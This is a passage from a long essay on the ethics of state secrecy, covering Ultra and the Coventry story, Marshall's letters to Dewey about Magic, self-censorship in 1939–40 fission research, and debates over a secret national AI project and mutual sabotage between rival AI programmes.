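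The story is also close to what officials believed. John Colville, one of the secretaries Churchill sent to the shelter, wrote that everyone who handled decrypts knew they must not arouse German suspicions for "ephemeral advantages". He added that "no dilemma arose" over Coventry, because nobody knew the target until the beams revealed it. Had a decrypt named the city, those officials would have had to choose whether to stay silent. An important question is whether silence would then have been right.

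### Certain deaths and uncertain ones

Suppose Ultra is the only source that identifies the city, and a public warning would certainly save 400 people. If Ultra stays secret, it will save another 20,000 lives over the rest of the war. A warning carries a 5 per cent risk of exposing it, and silence carries none. A warning would therefore save 400 people but lead to an expected 1,000 more deaths later (5 per cent of 20,000). A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would stay silent.

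The answer changes if the risk of exposure is below 2 per cent, because the expected loss is then less than 400 lives. This is the same trade-off as in Axelrod and Iliev's model, with lives as the stakes. But nobody in 1940 could have told a 1 per cent risk from a 5 per cent one, or said whether Ultra would save 5,000 people or 50,000. The break-even risk would be 8 per cent if it saved 5,000 and 0.8 per cent if it saved 50,000. The people making these estimates would also be the ones guarding the secret, and they are likely to overrate its value.

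Even if the estimates are right, the secret would have survived the warning in nineteen cases out of twenty, and in those cases the 400 die for nothing. Nobody would find out that they had. A defender of silence can reply that the decision is about a policy. If officials give a warning like this every time, then after the fourteenth the secret is more likely to have been lost than kept. But Ultra can save those 20,000 people only if somebody acts on it later, and acting will usually risk exposing the secret too. Someone in Coventry could fairly ask why that risk is worth taking for a convoy next spring and not for them. The answer would have to be that more lives will be at stake then, or that the convoy's commander will have better cover for acting.

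People's intuitions about such gambles are unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600. One plan would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Of those asked, 72 per cent preferred the certain plan. When another group read about the same plans in terms of deaths, 78 per cent preferred the gamble. Silence over Coventry can likewise be described as letting 400 people die for certain or as making sure of saving 20,000, and an adviser could probably get the decision they wanted by choosing the description.

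### What the government owes the city

This calculation leaves out any special duty to the people in danger. According to FAS, the American duty to warn covers threats to places as well as named people, so it would apply to a city, but its exception for intelligence sources would apply too. In the Tarasoff case, a court set a stricter duty to warn for a professional bound by confidentiality. A counsellor at the University of California, Berkeley, learned that a client planned to kill his former girlfriend, and broke confidentiality to tell the police. They investigated but took no further action, and the client killed her. The court held that the counsellor should have notified the woman or her family.

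The counsellor might have answered that clients who fear exposure will stop confiding, so therapists will hear of fewer threats in future. This is much the same as the argument for protecting Ultra, but it is weaker because therapy will go on even if a few clients become more guarded, whereas the Germans could have changed Enigma for everyone. A duty to warn therefore seems to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to stay silent, but it doesn't settle what they have to prove.

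If the story were true, Churchill's defenders could also say that the Germans killed the people of Coventry and he only allowed it. Many philosophers think this difference matters. Warren Quinn held that it takes much stronger reasons to justify harming someone than to justify failing to help them. But parents who let their child starve can't excuse themselves this way, because they had a particular duty to feed the child. A government that has taken charge of air defence has a similar duty to the people it defends.

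It also matters how the government stays silent. If officials cancel the sirens or call back the fighters, they take away protection that people already had. Jeff McMahan counts this as merely allowing harm only if whoever removes the protection also provided it, and the protection either depended on their continued effort or was not yet working. Cancelling the sirens would probably count as allowing harm, since the government had installed them and had to keep operating them. Matthew Hanser thinks that preventing a rescue is worse when what the victims need doesn't belong to the person who prevents the rescue. Coventry's taxpayers had helped pay for both the sirens and Bletchley. Some ways of protecting a source harm people directly under any theory, such as telling a city in danger that it is safe, or bombing extra factories to disguise the choice of target.

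Unknown people who may die later, such as sailors on a convoy, are just as real as victims who can be identified now, though many people feel that identifiable victims have a stronger claim. Nor could anyone have identified the victims in Coventry beforehand. About 194,000 people lived there, so by Gilbert's count of the dead each had roughly a 1 in 380 chance of dying that night. If people in 1939 had not known where the bombs would fall, they might all have accepted a policy of silence that lowered everyone's overall risk. That reasoning is much less convincing for a missionary whose name is on a death list, or for a factory town that the enemy attacks repeatedly while safer places benefit.

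### Dirty hands

The American political theorist Michael Walzer argued in 1973 that a leader may sometimes be right to do something that is still morally wrong. He called this the problem of dirty hands, after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. In one of his examples, a leader orders the torture of a suspected terrorist in the hope of saving hundreds of people. If silence over Coventry were like this, the leader could be right to stay silent and still be guilty of wronging the city.

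Walzer later required much stronger reasons for dirty hands. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he argued that a "supreme emergency" had justified British bombing of German civilians until roughly the end of 1941, because a Nazi victory would have been so terrible. By 2004 he accepted dirty hands only when a community's continued existence was at stake. C. A. J. Coady objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* that Walzer confuses the survival of a community's members with the survival of its way of life, which seems a much weaker reason for killing innocent people. The philosopher Igor Primoratz also finds Walzer's position too vague and permissive, and thinks deliberately killing civilians is almost absolutely wrong.

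November 1940 falls within Walzer's emergency, but the danger may by then have been less than supreme. Coady points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Problem of Dirty Hands* that Britain had won the Battle of Britain that summer, which ended the likelihood of a German invasion. U-boats could still have starved the country. But a Bletchley paper of 20 November, quoted by Ghostbombers, reported that there were too few codebreaking machines even for the air force ciphers and that naval work was "at a standstill". A claim that week that Britain's survival depended on Ultra would have rested on what the codebreakers might do later.

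Supreme emergency may be the wrong test for silence, since Walzer designed it for leaders who deliberately kill the innocent. Letting people die probably needs less justification, so his 1973 account of dirty hands fits better. Kai Nielsen thinks even that account is confused. He argues that a leader who chooses the lesser of two evils has acted rightly and may feel guilty without being guilty.

The disagreement matters more when the decision is secret. If Walzer is right, the leader owes something to the people he wronged, but they can't blame or forgive him for a decision they don't know about. Churchill died in 1965, nine years before the public learned about Ultra, so if the Coventry story had been true, nobody in the city could have asked him about it.

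### If the facts were different

The case for silence is much weaker if officials could have given a partial warning, an option left out of the supposed choice between evacuating Coventry and doing nothing. Suppose that they don't name the city but quietly send in fire crews and open more shelters, which saves 250 people and carries a 0.5 per cent risk to the secret. The expected loss from that risk is 100 lives, so this is better than silence or a full warning. Coventry had already had sixteen raids in a month, so extra fire engines would hardly have needed a cover story. A leader who has a fairly safe way to help can no longer plead necessity, and the difference between doing and allowing harm does little to excuse someone who could easily have prevented it.

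As in Axelrod and Iliev's model, there is also less reason to protect a secret that will soon be lost anyway. Suppose the Germans are about to replace Enigma, and Ultra can save only 1,000 more people before they do. The warning is then worth giving unless the risk of exposing Ultra is above 40 per cent. Officials would also struggle to plead supreme emergency for a source with only a few weeks left. But they would need good evidence that the change was coming, because otherwise they might lose years of intelligence by acting on a rumour.

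Some arguments also depend on whether the people who decide share the danger. For a consequentialist, 400 deaths count the same whether or not the prime minister is at risk too. But in 2008 Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that a bystander may not turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a stranger, because most of us would not turn it onto ourselves to save the five. William FitzPatrick replied that morality can't demand that kind of self-sacrifice, but there is still a strong reason to reduce the number of deaths. This seems right about the trolley, where anyone can count the people on the track. Over Coventry, the people deciding would have to guess the numbers, and it is easier to believe a guess that favours silence when the danger falls on someone else.

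In Gilbert's account, Churchill went back to London on the night of the raid because he thought the bombers were coming there. The writer David Irving believes Churchill had learned that Coventry was the target and climbed to the Air Ministry roof knowing he was probably safe. Beach (2015) compares the two accounts and trusts Gilbert's more.

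## The letter to Thomas Dewey and secrecy from voters

A secret kept from an enemy can also stop voters from judging the officials who keep it. In the 1944 American presidential election, Thomas Dewey, the Republican governor of New York, ran against Franklin Roosevelt. Some of Roosevelt's enemies believed he had known about the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in advance and let it happen. Much of the evidence for or against this was in Magic, the American decrypts of Japanese diplomatic messages, and Japan was still using the same codes.

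According to the CIA's *The Soldier-Statesman in the Secret World*, Navy Secretary James Forrestal warned the White House in September that an army officer had told Dewey's staff about the supposed foreknowledge, and that Dewey would give a major speech about it. General Marshall decided to write to Dewey without telling the president. In a memo among the NSA's Marshall papers (1981), he told Admiral Ernest King, the head of the navy, that the letter "puts him on the spot, and I hate to do it". He also considered secretly warning Joseph Martin, the Republican leader in the House, without telling him that Dewey had the same facts.

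### What Marshall told Dewey

Colonel Carter Clarke, who ran the army branch that handled Magic, took the letter to Dewey in Tulsa on 26 September, wearing civilian clothes. The NSA's copy of the first letter (1944) shows that Marshall asked Dewey, near the top, either to promise not to tell anyone what followed or to stop reading and hand the letter back. Dewey stopped reading. According to HistoryNet, he had noticed the word "cryptograph" further down, and he told Clarke he already knew that the United States had read Japanese codes before Pearl Harbor and that at least two of them were still in use. He was also sure that Roosevelt was behind the letter. His objection to the promise was reasonable, because such a promise would let an official silence any critic by telling him in confidence what he already knew.

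Marshall tried again the next day. In the NSA's copy of the second letter (1944), he asked Dewey to keep secret only what Dewey did not already know and did not later learn from someone else. Marshall also gave his word that neither the president nor the secretary of war knew he was writing. Dewey still insisted on keeping a copy and letting his adviser Elliott Bell read it. Bell said he had heard first-hand that decrypts had made the victory at Midway possible, so the secret was already spreading among Roosevelt's opponents.

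To persuade Dewey, Marshall also told him that American codebreakers had built their own version of the Japanese cipher machine. The Allies' main source on Hitler's intentions was Baron Oshima, the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, who reported his conversations with Hitler in the codes that Japan had used before Pearl Harbor. Decrypts had enabled the Navy to send its few available ships to the right place for the battle of the Coral Sea. Without decrypts, the fleet would almost certainly have been some 3,000 miles from Midway. American submarines were sinking so many Japanese ships because they knew the convoys' routes and sailing dates, and Admiral Halsey had used the same kind of information to time his current raids on Manila Bay. Marshall added that the Allies were reading German codes too, and that the British had sources known only to the prime minister, the chiefs of staff and a few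 other officials.

Marshall also gave evidence of how easily the Americans could lose this intelligence. American agents had secretly searched Japanese offices in Portugal without telling the codebreakers. Japan responded by changing its military attachés' code worldwide, and more than a year later the Americans still could not read the new one. Marshall also complained about a recent speech by Congressman Harness, which he thought would clearly suggest to the Japanese that their codes had been broken, although the American public would probably not notice. This makes it difficult to compromise between secrecy and disclosure, because a hint too vague to inform voters might still alert the Japanese.

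### What Dewey gave up

Dewey kept the secret. He did not discuss the Pearl Harbor attack at all during the campaign, according to *Marshall questioned on Pearl Harbor final warning delay* (1945), a newspaper report from the later hearings. This was more than Marshall had asked for, since his concern was the codes. But Dewey could hardly have made the charge about Pearl Harbor convincingly without the intercepts, which Marshall himself called "the most vital evidence in the Pearl Harbor matter". If Dewey had mentioned Magic after reading the letter, the White House could also have accused him of helping Japan.

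In the letter, Marshall also gave his own answer to the political question. He wrote that the intercepts had made no reference to Japanese intentions towards Hawaii until a final message, which he received only on 8 December, the day after the attack. Dewey could not check this. An army intelligence officer later told Congress that in October 1941 he had seen an intercept showing that Japanese intelligence was mapping the positions of warships in Pearl Harbor. He sent it to Marshall, among others, but Marshall later did not recall seeing it. Marshall may have written in good faith, since mapping the harbour did not necessarily mean that an attack was planned, but Dewey, a former prosecutor, would still have wanted to see the intercept.

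Marshall also had a personal interest in the matter, because an army board was investigating his conduct before Pearl Harbor. The board reported in early November and criticised him for not sending important information to Hawaii promptly and not knowing how ready the army there was. According to the CIA, Roosevelt thought the board's findings "wicked" and kept them under seal for the rest of the war. A navy inquiry also criticised officials in Washington. According to the Department of Defense, the government classified both reports and issued only brief press statements.

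Two official inquiries supported the charge that Washington had been negligent. The graver charge, that Roosevelt deliberately allowed the attack, is probably false, and the army board did not suggest that Marshall had known of it beforehand. The army report was finished so close to the election on 7 November that voters might not have seen it even under a more open government. They did have the Roberts report of January 1942, which blamed the commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Kimmel and General Short, but officials had removed every reference to the decrypts from it. Kimmel and Short were therefore among those harmed by the secrecy, because the public could not ask whether Washington should have told the two men more.

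There is no good evidence that Marshall was trying to help Roosevelt win. He told the president's aide Harry Hopkins about the letters only in late October. In one partly illegible draft, Marshall seems to have asked Dewey to use his influence over Congress's investigation, but he left that request out of the letters he sent. After the election he sent an officer to show Dewey some current decrypts. Dewey offered to try to suppress a coming debate in Congress about Pearl Harbor, and Marshall replied that he had no further requests.

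Marshall could perhaps have offered Dewey a way to test his claim. A judge trusted by both parties might have read the 1941 intercepts and told voters whether Washington had been negligent, without mentioning codes. But the Japanese might have wondered what the judge had been reading, and the vote was only six weeks away. Marshall was probably right to ask for silence about the codes, given what he knew about the submarines and the lost attaché code. Leaving Dewey with only the word of someone under investigation is harder to defend.

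### The Chicago Tribune and Midway

Two years earlier, the government had tried to prosecute a newspaper for revealing the same kind of secret. On 7 June 1942, just after the battle of Midway, the Chicago Tribune reported that the navy had known of the Japanese plan in advance, and named the Japanese ships. According to the historian Prados (2017), the details matched a secret message from Admiral Nimitz, including its mistakes. A Tribune reporter, Stanley Johnston, had obtained the details on the ship that brought him home from the Coral Sea. King held a press conference the day the story appeared to hide how the navy had known. Closely following a script by Marshall, he said that almost anybody looking at a map could have seen that Midway was a likely target.

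Roosevelt wanted the government to act against the Tribune, which strongly opposed him and had published American war plans just before Pearl Harbor. The prosecutor doubted he could win. Under the Espionage Act he would have to show that the defendants meant to harm the United States, and the law targeted handing over documents more than passing information. The censorship code did not forbid naming enemy ships, and Johnston had never signed an agreement to submit his articles to a censor.

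The Justice Department dropped the espionage charge against Johnston but announced in August that a grand jury would consider the case. Time reported that the government would not say what secret the newspaper had given away, although scores of people in Washington had a good idea. King then refused to let any naval intelligence officer testify because he thought a trial would keep the story in the news and give Japan more chances to realise what had happened. The jurors never learned why the article was dangerous and refused to indict anyone.

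Marshall had a similar problem in 1943, when he learned that General Alexander Patch had talked about the Yamamoto ambush at a lunch in Washington. Punishing Patch would attract publicity and make the leak worse, but a secret punishment would not deter others. Patch seems to have escaped with a reprimand. Persuading Dewey privately avoided this problem, which is probably why it worked better than taking the Tribune to court. It also meant that nobody outside the conversation could object.

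The grand jury's records stayed sealed until December 2016, when historians and press groups won a lawsuit to open them. The government argued only that the court had no authority to release the records, and no longer claimed that national security required secrecy.

### Ultra after the war

The public learned about Magic much sooner. Life magazine revealed the existence of Marshall's letters in September 1945, and in December a congressional committee released them despite his protests, as Papers Past's *Pearl Harbour Muddle* reported at the time. Marshall had argued in September that the Americans had no right to disclose parts of the letter that concerned British interests. Some people evidently suspected that officials had suppressed the facts for "purely political" reasons, since an army memo in the NSA's records (1945) lists this idea, apparently among mistaken impressions left by the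 hearings.

The published letter included Marshall's statement that the Allies had broken German codes. A careful reader in 1945 could have learned from it that something like Ultra existed, but not its name, its scale or how much the Allied armies had relied on it. The British government kept these details officially secret until 1974, when it allowed Frederick Winterbotham to publish his memoir, although Polish and French authors had already told parts of the story.

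Officials had several reasons for this silence. In *Policing the Past* (2004), the historian Richard Aldrich uses British government papers to describe how intelligence chiefs planned to control what historians would learn. The chiefs wanted to keep breaking other countries' ciphers, which would be harder if those countries knew how completely Germany's had failed. This reason is well documented for the United States too. In August 1945 President Truman ordered officials not to release anything about past or present codebreaking without his approval. The British also feared that Germans would say the Allies had beaten them by trickery, and would invent another myth like the "stab in the back" after the First World War. That worry was real in 1945, but it can hardly explain why Ultra was still secret in the 1960s. Many writers also say that Britain gave or sold Enigma machines to other governments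 and then read their messages. This is plausible, but there is little public evidence about who received the machines or what Britain read.

While Ultra remained secret, historians had to explain the war without one of its main sources of intelligence. Churchill left it out of his six-volume history. Accounts of the Atlantic battle repeated wartime cover stories, giving radar and direction finding some of the credit that belonged to codebreaking. General Montgomery became known for foreseeing Rommel's 1942 attack at Alam Halfa, which Ultra had confirmed to him. Freyberg died in 1963 without being able to explain publicly what he had known about the German attack on Crete.

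The codebreakers also lost credit. When Alan Turing, who helped design the bombes, died in 1954, hardly anyone outside intelligence circles knew about his wartime work. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, had built Colossus, an electronic machine that helped Bletchley break another German cipher. He could not mention it while the American ENIAC, built later, became famous as the first electronic computer.

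### Could the rule have been public?

Immanuel Kant argued in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if making its principle public would defeat the principle's purpose. This test applies to principles rather than particular plans, so it does not forbid every ambush. Governments already assumed that their enemies were trying to read their messages and would keep any success secret. A general policy of secret codebreaking therefore passes the test fairly easily.

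Whether Marshall's letter passes Kant's publicity test depends on the principle behind it. Marshall could have announced in peacetime that commanders would ask candidates not to reveal sources that were still saving lives, but no government could announce that it would hide its failures from voters until after an election, because voters would then assume the worst. Marshall seems to have acted on the first principle, which is more defensible. Sealing the army report looks more like concealing failure, since at least one of its criticisms, that Marshall did not know how ready the forces in Hawaii were, had nothing to do with codes. Kant also recognised that passing the test does not make an action right, because a powerful enough ruler can announce an unjust policy and carry it out anyway.

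In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson calls for an actual public debate. Citizens or their representatives need not know each secret, but they must have had the chance to discuss and accept the rule that allows secrets of that kind. This test, called second-order publicity, is stricter than Kant's and better for governments, because officials who only imagine the debate will probably assume that the public would accept their rule.

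The Tribune prosecution does badly on Thompson's test because the public rules about what newspapers could print mostly favoured the Tribune. The Dewey letter does not clearly pass either. Americans had openly accepted wartime censorship, but nobody had debated what the head of the army could ask of a candidate trying to defeat his commander-in-chief. Dewey's consent does not settle the matter, because voters also had an interest in the information, which he could not waive for them.

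Marshall could reply that such a debate was impossible in September 1944. If Congress had discussed whether candidates could mention broken codes that the enemy still used, Japan would have changed its codes. Debating a category of secret can reveal the secret itself, especially if the category is narrow or the debate starts just when someone needs to keep such a secret.

Legislators can partly avoid this by debating a broader category of information in advance. In 1950 Congress made it a crime to publish classified information about communications intelligence, without naming a specific code, and let congressional committees still demand it. But broad rules give the public less notice of what is being kept secret. A voter who had read a law like this before the 1944 election would not have guessed that it covered the best evidence about Pearl Harbor. An independent reviewer would still have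 had to read the intercepts and judge whether officials were withholding them to protect a source or to protect themselves.

After 1945, the danger of exposure was a weaker excuse for avoiding a debate about Ultra. Marshall's published letter had already mentioned the German codes, and the Soviet Union knew more. A Soviet agent had worked at Bletchley, and in April 1945 Marshall had told Soviet officers that intelligence he had sent them came from intercepted Japanese messages. Parliament could have discussed how long to keep wartime codebreaking secret without telling Moscow much that was new. Some technical details might have needed protection for decades, but that was no reason to hide Ultra's existence from the British public.

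## Fission research in 1940 and proposals for a secret AI programme

The governments that ran Ultra and Magic could order the people who knew about them to keep quiet, but the physicists who first saw how to release nuclear energy were under no such orders. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits its nucleus. If each split, or fission, released enough new neutrons to split more atoms, the result would be a self-sustaining chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Several laboratories could look for the new neutrons, and any of them could end the secrecy by publishing.

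Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee, had worried about this for longer than anyone. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how he thought of a chain reaction in 1933, patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. His British colleagues suspected that he wanted the patent for money. They also thought the reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind at the time.

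By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, where he shared his worry with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

### Why the French published

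On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, later Joliot-Curie, who led the French work. The letter warned of bombs, but mainly explained that Szilard might send a cable later if the Americans agreed on anything. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered a firmer message, that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned that he was working on fission, but said nothing about secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French announced that fission releases neutrons.

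The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and had asked their journal to delay the papers. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had published how many neutrons each fission released, and a chain reaction depends on that number. Columbia's estimate was about two (the true figure is about 2.5), which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Szilard also thought continued silence would force Joliot to cooperate, since the Americans could read his results without showing him theirs.

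On 31 March Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf finally cabled Paris with a specific plan. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted it could work.

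Joliot refused to withhold publication. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official American account, attributes his refusal to a letter published in an American journal. The cables that Weart found suggest that the reason was instead a news release of 24 February about neutrons that a Washington group had seen. These neutrons came from a side effect of fission and were too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this the next day, but Joliot still wanted to publish.

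Joliot had better reasons for rejecting secrecy than the news release. He believed in open science, and he expected private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. His group thought that nuclear power would come long before a bomb, and it might not get money to develop power if others published first. The scheme also seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, since neither Fermi nor Bohr had written in support of it. Joliot could also reasonably doubt that everyone would comply. If five laboratories each had a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all five would do so was 59 per cent. If one laboratory published, those that kept quiet would lose the credit without keeping the work secret.

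On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which was too high but convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn the government. German physicists wrote separately to the education ministry and the War Office, and official programmes followed in both countries. Weart thinks Szilard came "within an inch of success". That may overstate how close he came, because German scientists already knew about fission and could have measured the neutrons themselves. But only Columbia and Paris were doing the experiment that spring, so even a leaky agreement might have delayed the German programme by some months.

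### Scientists as censors

After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. Physicists in the neutral United States mostly kept publishing. Szilard withheld a paper on how to build a reactor, and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He saw that secrecy harmed young physicists more than famous ones, and suggested that the government pay them extra for the publications they gave up, but the government did nothing. In April 1940 an admiral told the scientists that they could get together and impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

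In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. He agreed to delay the paper. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the same process and hadn't noticed its connection to fission research. Nobody can expect scientists to withhold a result if they don't know why it is dangerous, so somebody who did know had to read papers before they were published.

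In 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just joined a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, asked journal editors on his own initiative to send him papers on fission before printing them. His colleagues reviewed the papers by post, let harmless ones through and circulated the others to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. This assurance dealt with much of the worry about credit.

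Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any official taking part. Breit had advantages that Szilard had lacked in 1939, because he wrote from inside the National Academy and did not need the French to agree. Germany was also overrunning France at the time, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. The censors understood the work far better than any official could have, but they answered to nobody outside their own field.

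### Graphite or heavy water

The most consequential paper that the Americans withheld may have been one on how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. Carbon, in the form of graphite, was cheap and plentiful, but it would work only if it absorbed almost no neutrons. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that it absorbed very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. Fermi kept it secret only after George Pegram, the senior physicist who had let the Columbia papers go to print in 1939, also asked him to.

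Later that year German physicists also measured carbon and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German programme turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen and came mainly from a single plant in Norway, but the programme never had enough. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Other historians give the measurement less weight. In 1941 another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, reported that impurities such as boron could explain the high absorption. Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, argues that army officials understood that very pure graphite might work but thought it too expensive to make when Norway could supply heavy water. If so, they would have learned little about the physics from Fermi's figure. Knowing that a rival had found purification worthwhile might still have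 persuaded them to pay for it. Even with graphite, Germany would have had to spend far more on the project than it did.

American secrecy also misled allies. French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 also favoured heavy water, and the British adopted their view that carbon was unpromising. The Americans could not hide a fact from an enemy without also hiding it from allies who could have used it, as with Ultra and the French army.

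### How silence becomes evidence

In 1940, the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and a colleague discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, and they reported this in the *Physical Review*. Early in 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant near Voronezh, Flyorov went to the university library to see how Western physicists had responded. He found no response and no papers on fission at all. The best-known people in the field had also stopped publishing. He took the silence as the best proof that scientists abroad were hard at work on a bomb, and he wrote to Soviet science officials and, in April, to Stalin. David Holloway quotes from these letters in *Stalin and the Bomb*.

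The letter probably did not persuade Stalin by itself. Soviet spies had obtained a secret British report on the bomb in the autumn of 1941, and the government ordered uranium research to resume only in September 1942. Flyorov had still reached the right conclusion without the spies' information.

His reasoning works because journals would rarely have gone silent for any other reason. Suppose he initially gave a Western bomb programme a 10 per cent chance. Suppose also that the chance of silence was 90 per cent if there was a programme and 5 per cent if there wasn't, since such an exciting subject would hardly disappear otherwise. In 1,000 such cases, 100 would involve a programme, and the journals would be silent in 90 of them. They would also be silent in 45 of the 900 cases without one. Silence therefore raises the chance of a programme from one in ten to two in three.

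The result depends heavily on how open the field was beforehand. If physicists had already kept most of their work private, so that the chance of silence without a programme was 60 per cent, the same silence would raise the chance of a programme only to about one in seven. A country that expects to need secrecy could therefore make its later silence less revealing by publishing less from the start, though this would hold back its own science somewhat. It could also keep publishing harmless work under the same famous names. Breit's committee did allow harmless papers to be published, but the famous physicists were busy working on the bomb.

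Silence can also lead people to the wrong conclusion. In January 1939 a secretary at Columbia opened a telegram by mistake, and Szilard learned that it read "JOLIOT'S EXPERIMENTS SECRET". He guessed that Joliot was working on fission. Joliot soon was, but he had probably not begun his fission experiments when the events behind the telegram took place. That August, Szilard helped write Albert Einstein's letter telling President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. This suggested a serious German effort. There was one, but it never came close to a bomb, and fear of it helped start the American programme.

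### When it pays to reveal

The United States revealed the bomb by using it in August 1945. Within days of the attack on Nagasaki, the government published Smyth's account, which explained the general physics but left out how to manufacture a weapon. This fits the advice in *Article Review 145*, Holmes's (2020) review of *Conceal or Reveal?*, that a government can show what it is able to do while hiding the technical details of its equipment. Holmes notes that appearances can matter more than performance. For example, Soviet warships in the 1970s looked more formidable than American ones because they carried their missiles on deck, although the American ships were better.

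Green and Long distinguish weapons that benefit from secrecy from those that depend on it. A new tank still works after an enemy learns about it, but a method of disabling missiles through a flaw in their electronics may stop working as soon as the enemy repairs the flaw. As with Canopy Wing, the choice between revealing and concealing such a method depends on how easily the rival could counter it. In 2016 Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, described American policy this way: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

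Extreme secrecy also makes a weapon harder to use. Green and Long describe classified war games in which many players could not know what the secret weapons did and had to trust that they would work. One person involved called the weapons "magic pixie dust". Holmes adds that crews who can never practise with a weapon in realistic conditions may use it badly.

Nuclear physics differed from most of Green and Long's examples because a rival who learned about the bomb could build one too. Allison and Herzog raised this risk of technological diffusion in *Correspondence* (2020), in response to Green and Long's theory. Artificial intelligence is closer to nuclear physics because a state that learns of a rival's better way to train models will want to copy it, whether or not it can find a defence against the models, so Green and Long's advice about countermeasures also has to cover imitation. A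 training method that fits on a few pages is worth hiding, since a rival could adopt it within weeks. A huge stock of computer chips is much safer to reveal because knowing about it doesn't help anyone make chips.

### The case for a closed national AI project

*Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024 by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that the United States should protect its most advanced AI work like a military secret. Aschenbrenner expected AI to be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027, and to become far more capable than people soon afterwards. He thought that military power would depend on such systems, that private companies could not protect them from foreign spies, and that the government would end up in charge of developing them.

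Aschenbrenner was mainly concerned that China might steal model weights and the methods that make training more efficient. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, which a thief could copy and run. He thought companies were protecting their training methods poorly, and used Fermi's graphite measurement as an example of how much a single technical secret can matter. He wanted the most sensitive work moved to secure sites, with researchers vetted and computers cut off from outside networks.

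He also argued that secrecy would make AI safer. A country two years ahead could pause development for six months to check whether its systems were under control, but a country two months ahead would be tempted to carry on. This is probably the best argument for a secret project, but it works only if the leader would use the time for safety and knows how far ahead it is, which is difficult if its rivals have made their own research secret in response.

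The graphite example is weaker evidence for secrecy than it appears. If Walker is right, cost had as much to do with the German decision as ignorance. Fermi's secret was also a single number, known to a few people, that had to be kept for only about five years. An AI project would have thousands of staff and many methods, some of which competitors might discover independently. Breit's committee also gave withheld papers to other American researchers who needed them. A closed AI project that shut out university scientists and rival companies would lose some of the people most likely to find its mistakes.

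### Sabotage and misjudgment

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the opposing case in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They thought that if the United States were building a system that might give it lasting dominance, China would spy on the project, then disrupt it covertly, and in the extreme case attack its data centres. The United States would do the same to a Chinese project. They called this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and expected it to discourage both sides from racing for control.

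This depends on each side being able to see roughly how far the other has got. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that rivals would have to rely on indirect signs such as chips and data centres, which may not show an important advance in methods. They could therefore miss a real danger or attack over an imagined one. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are also sceptical in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, partly because the owner of a damaged project could rebuild it.

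Secrecy can provoke an attack. Suppose a rival would lose 10 by sabotaging the project, mostly through retaliation, but would avoid a loss of 100 if the project was about to succeed. Sabotage is then worthwhile whenever the chance of imminent success is above 10 per cent. A rival that can see inside the project will attack only when success is imminent. A rival that can't, and puts the chance at 15 per cent, will attack anyway, and in 85 cases out of 100 the project will not have been about to succeed. If the rival puts the chance at 5 per cent, it will wait, and in 5 cases out of 100 it will fail to stop a project that was about to succeed.

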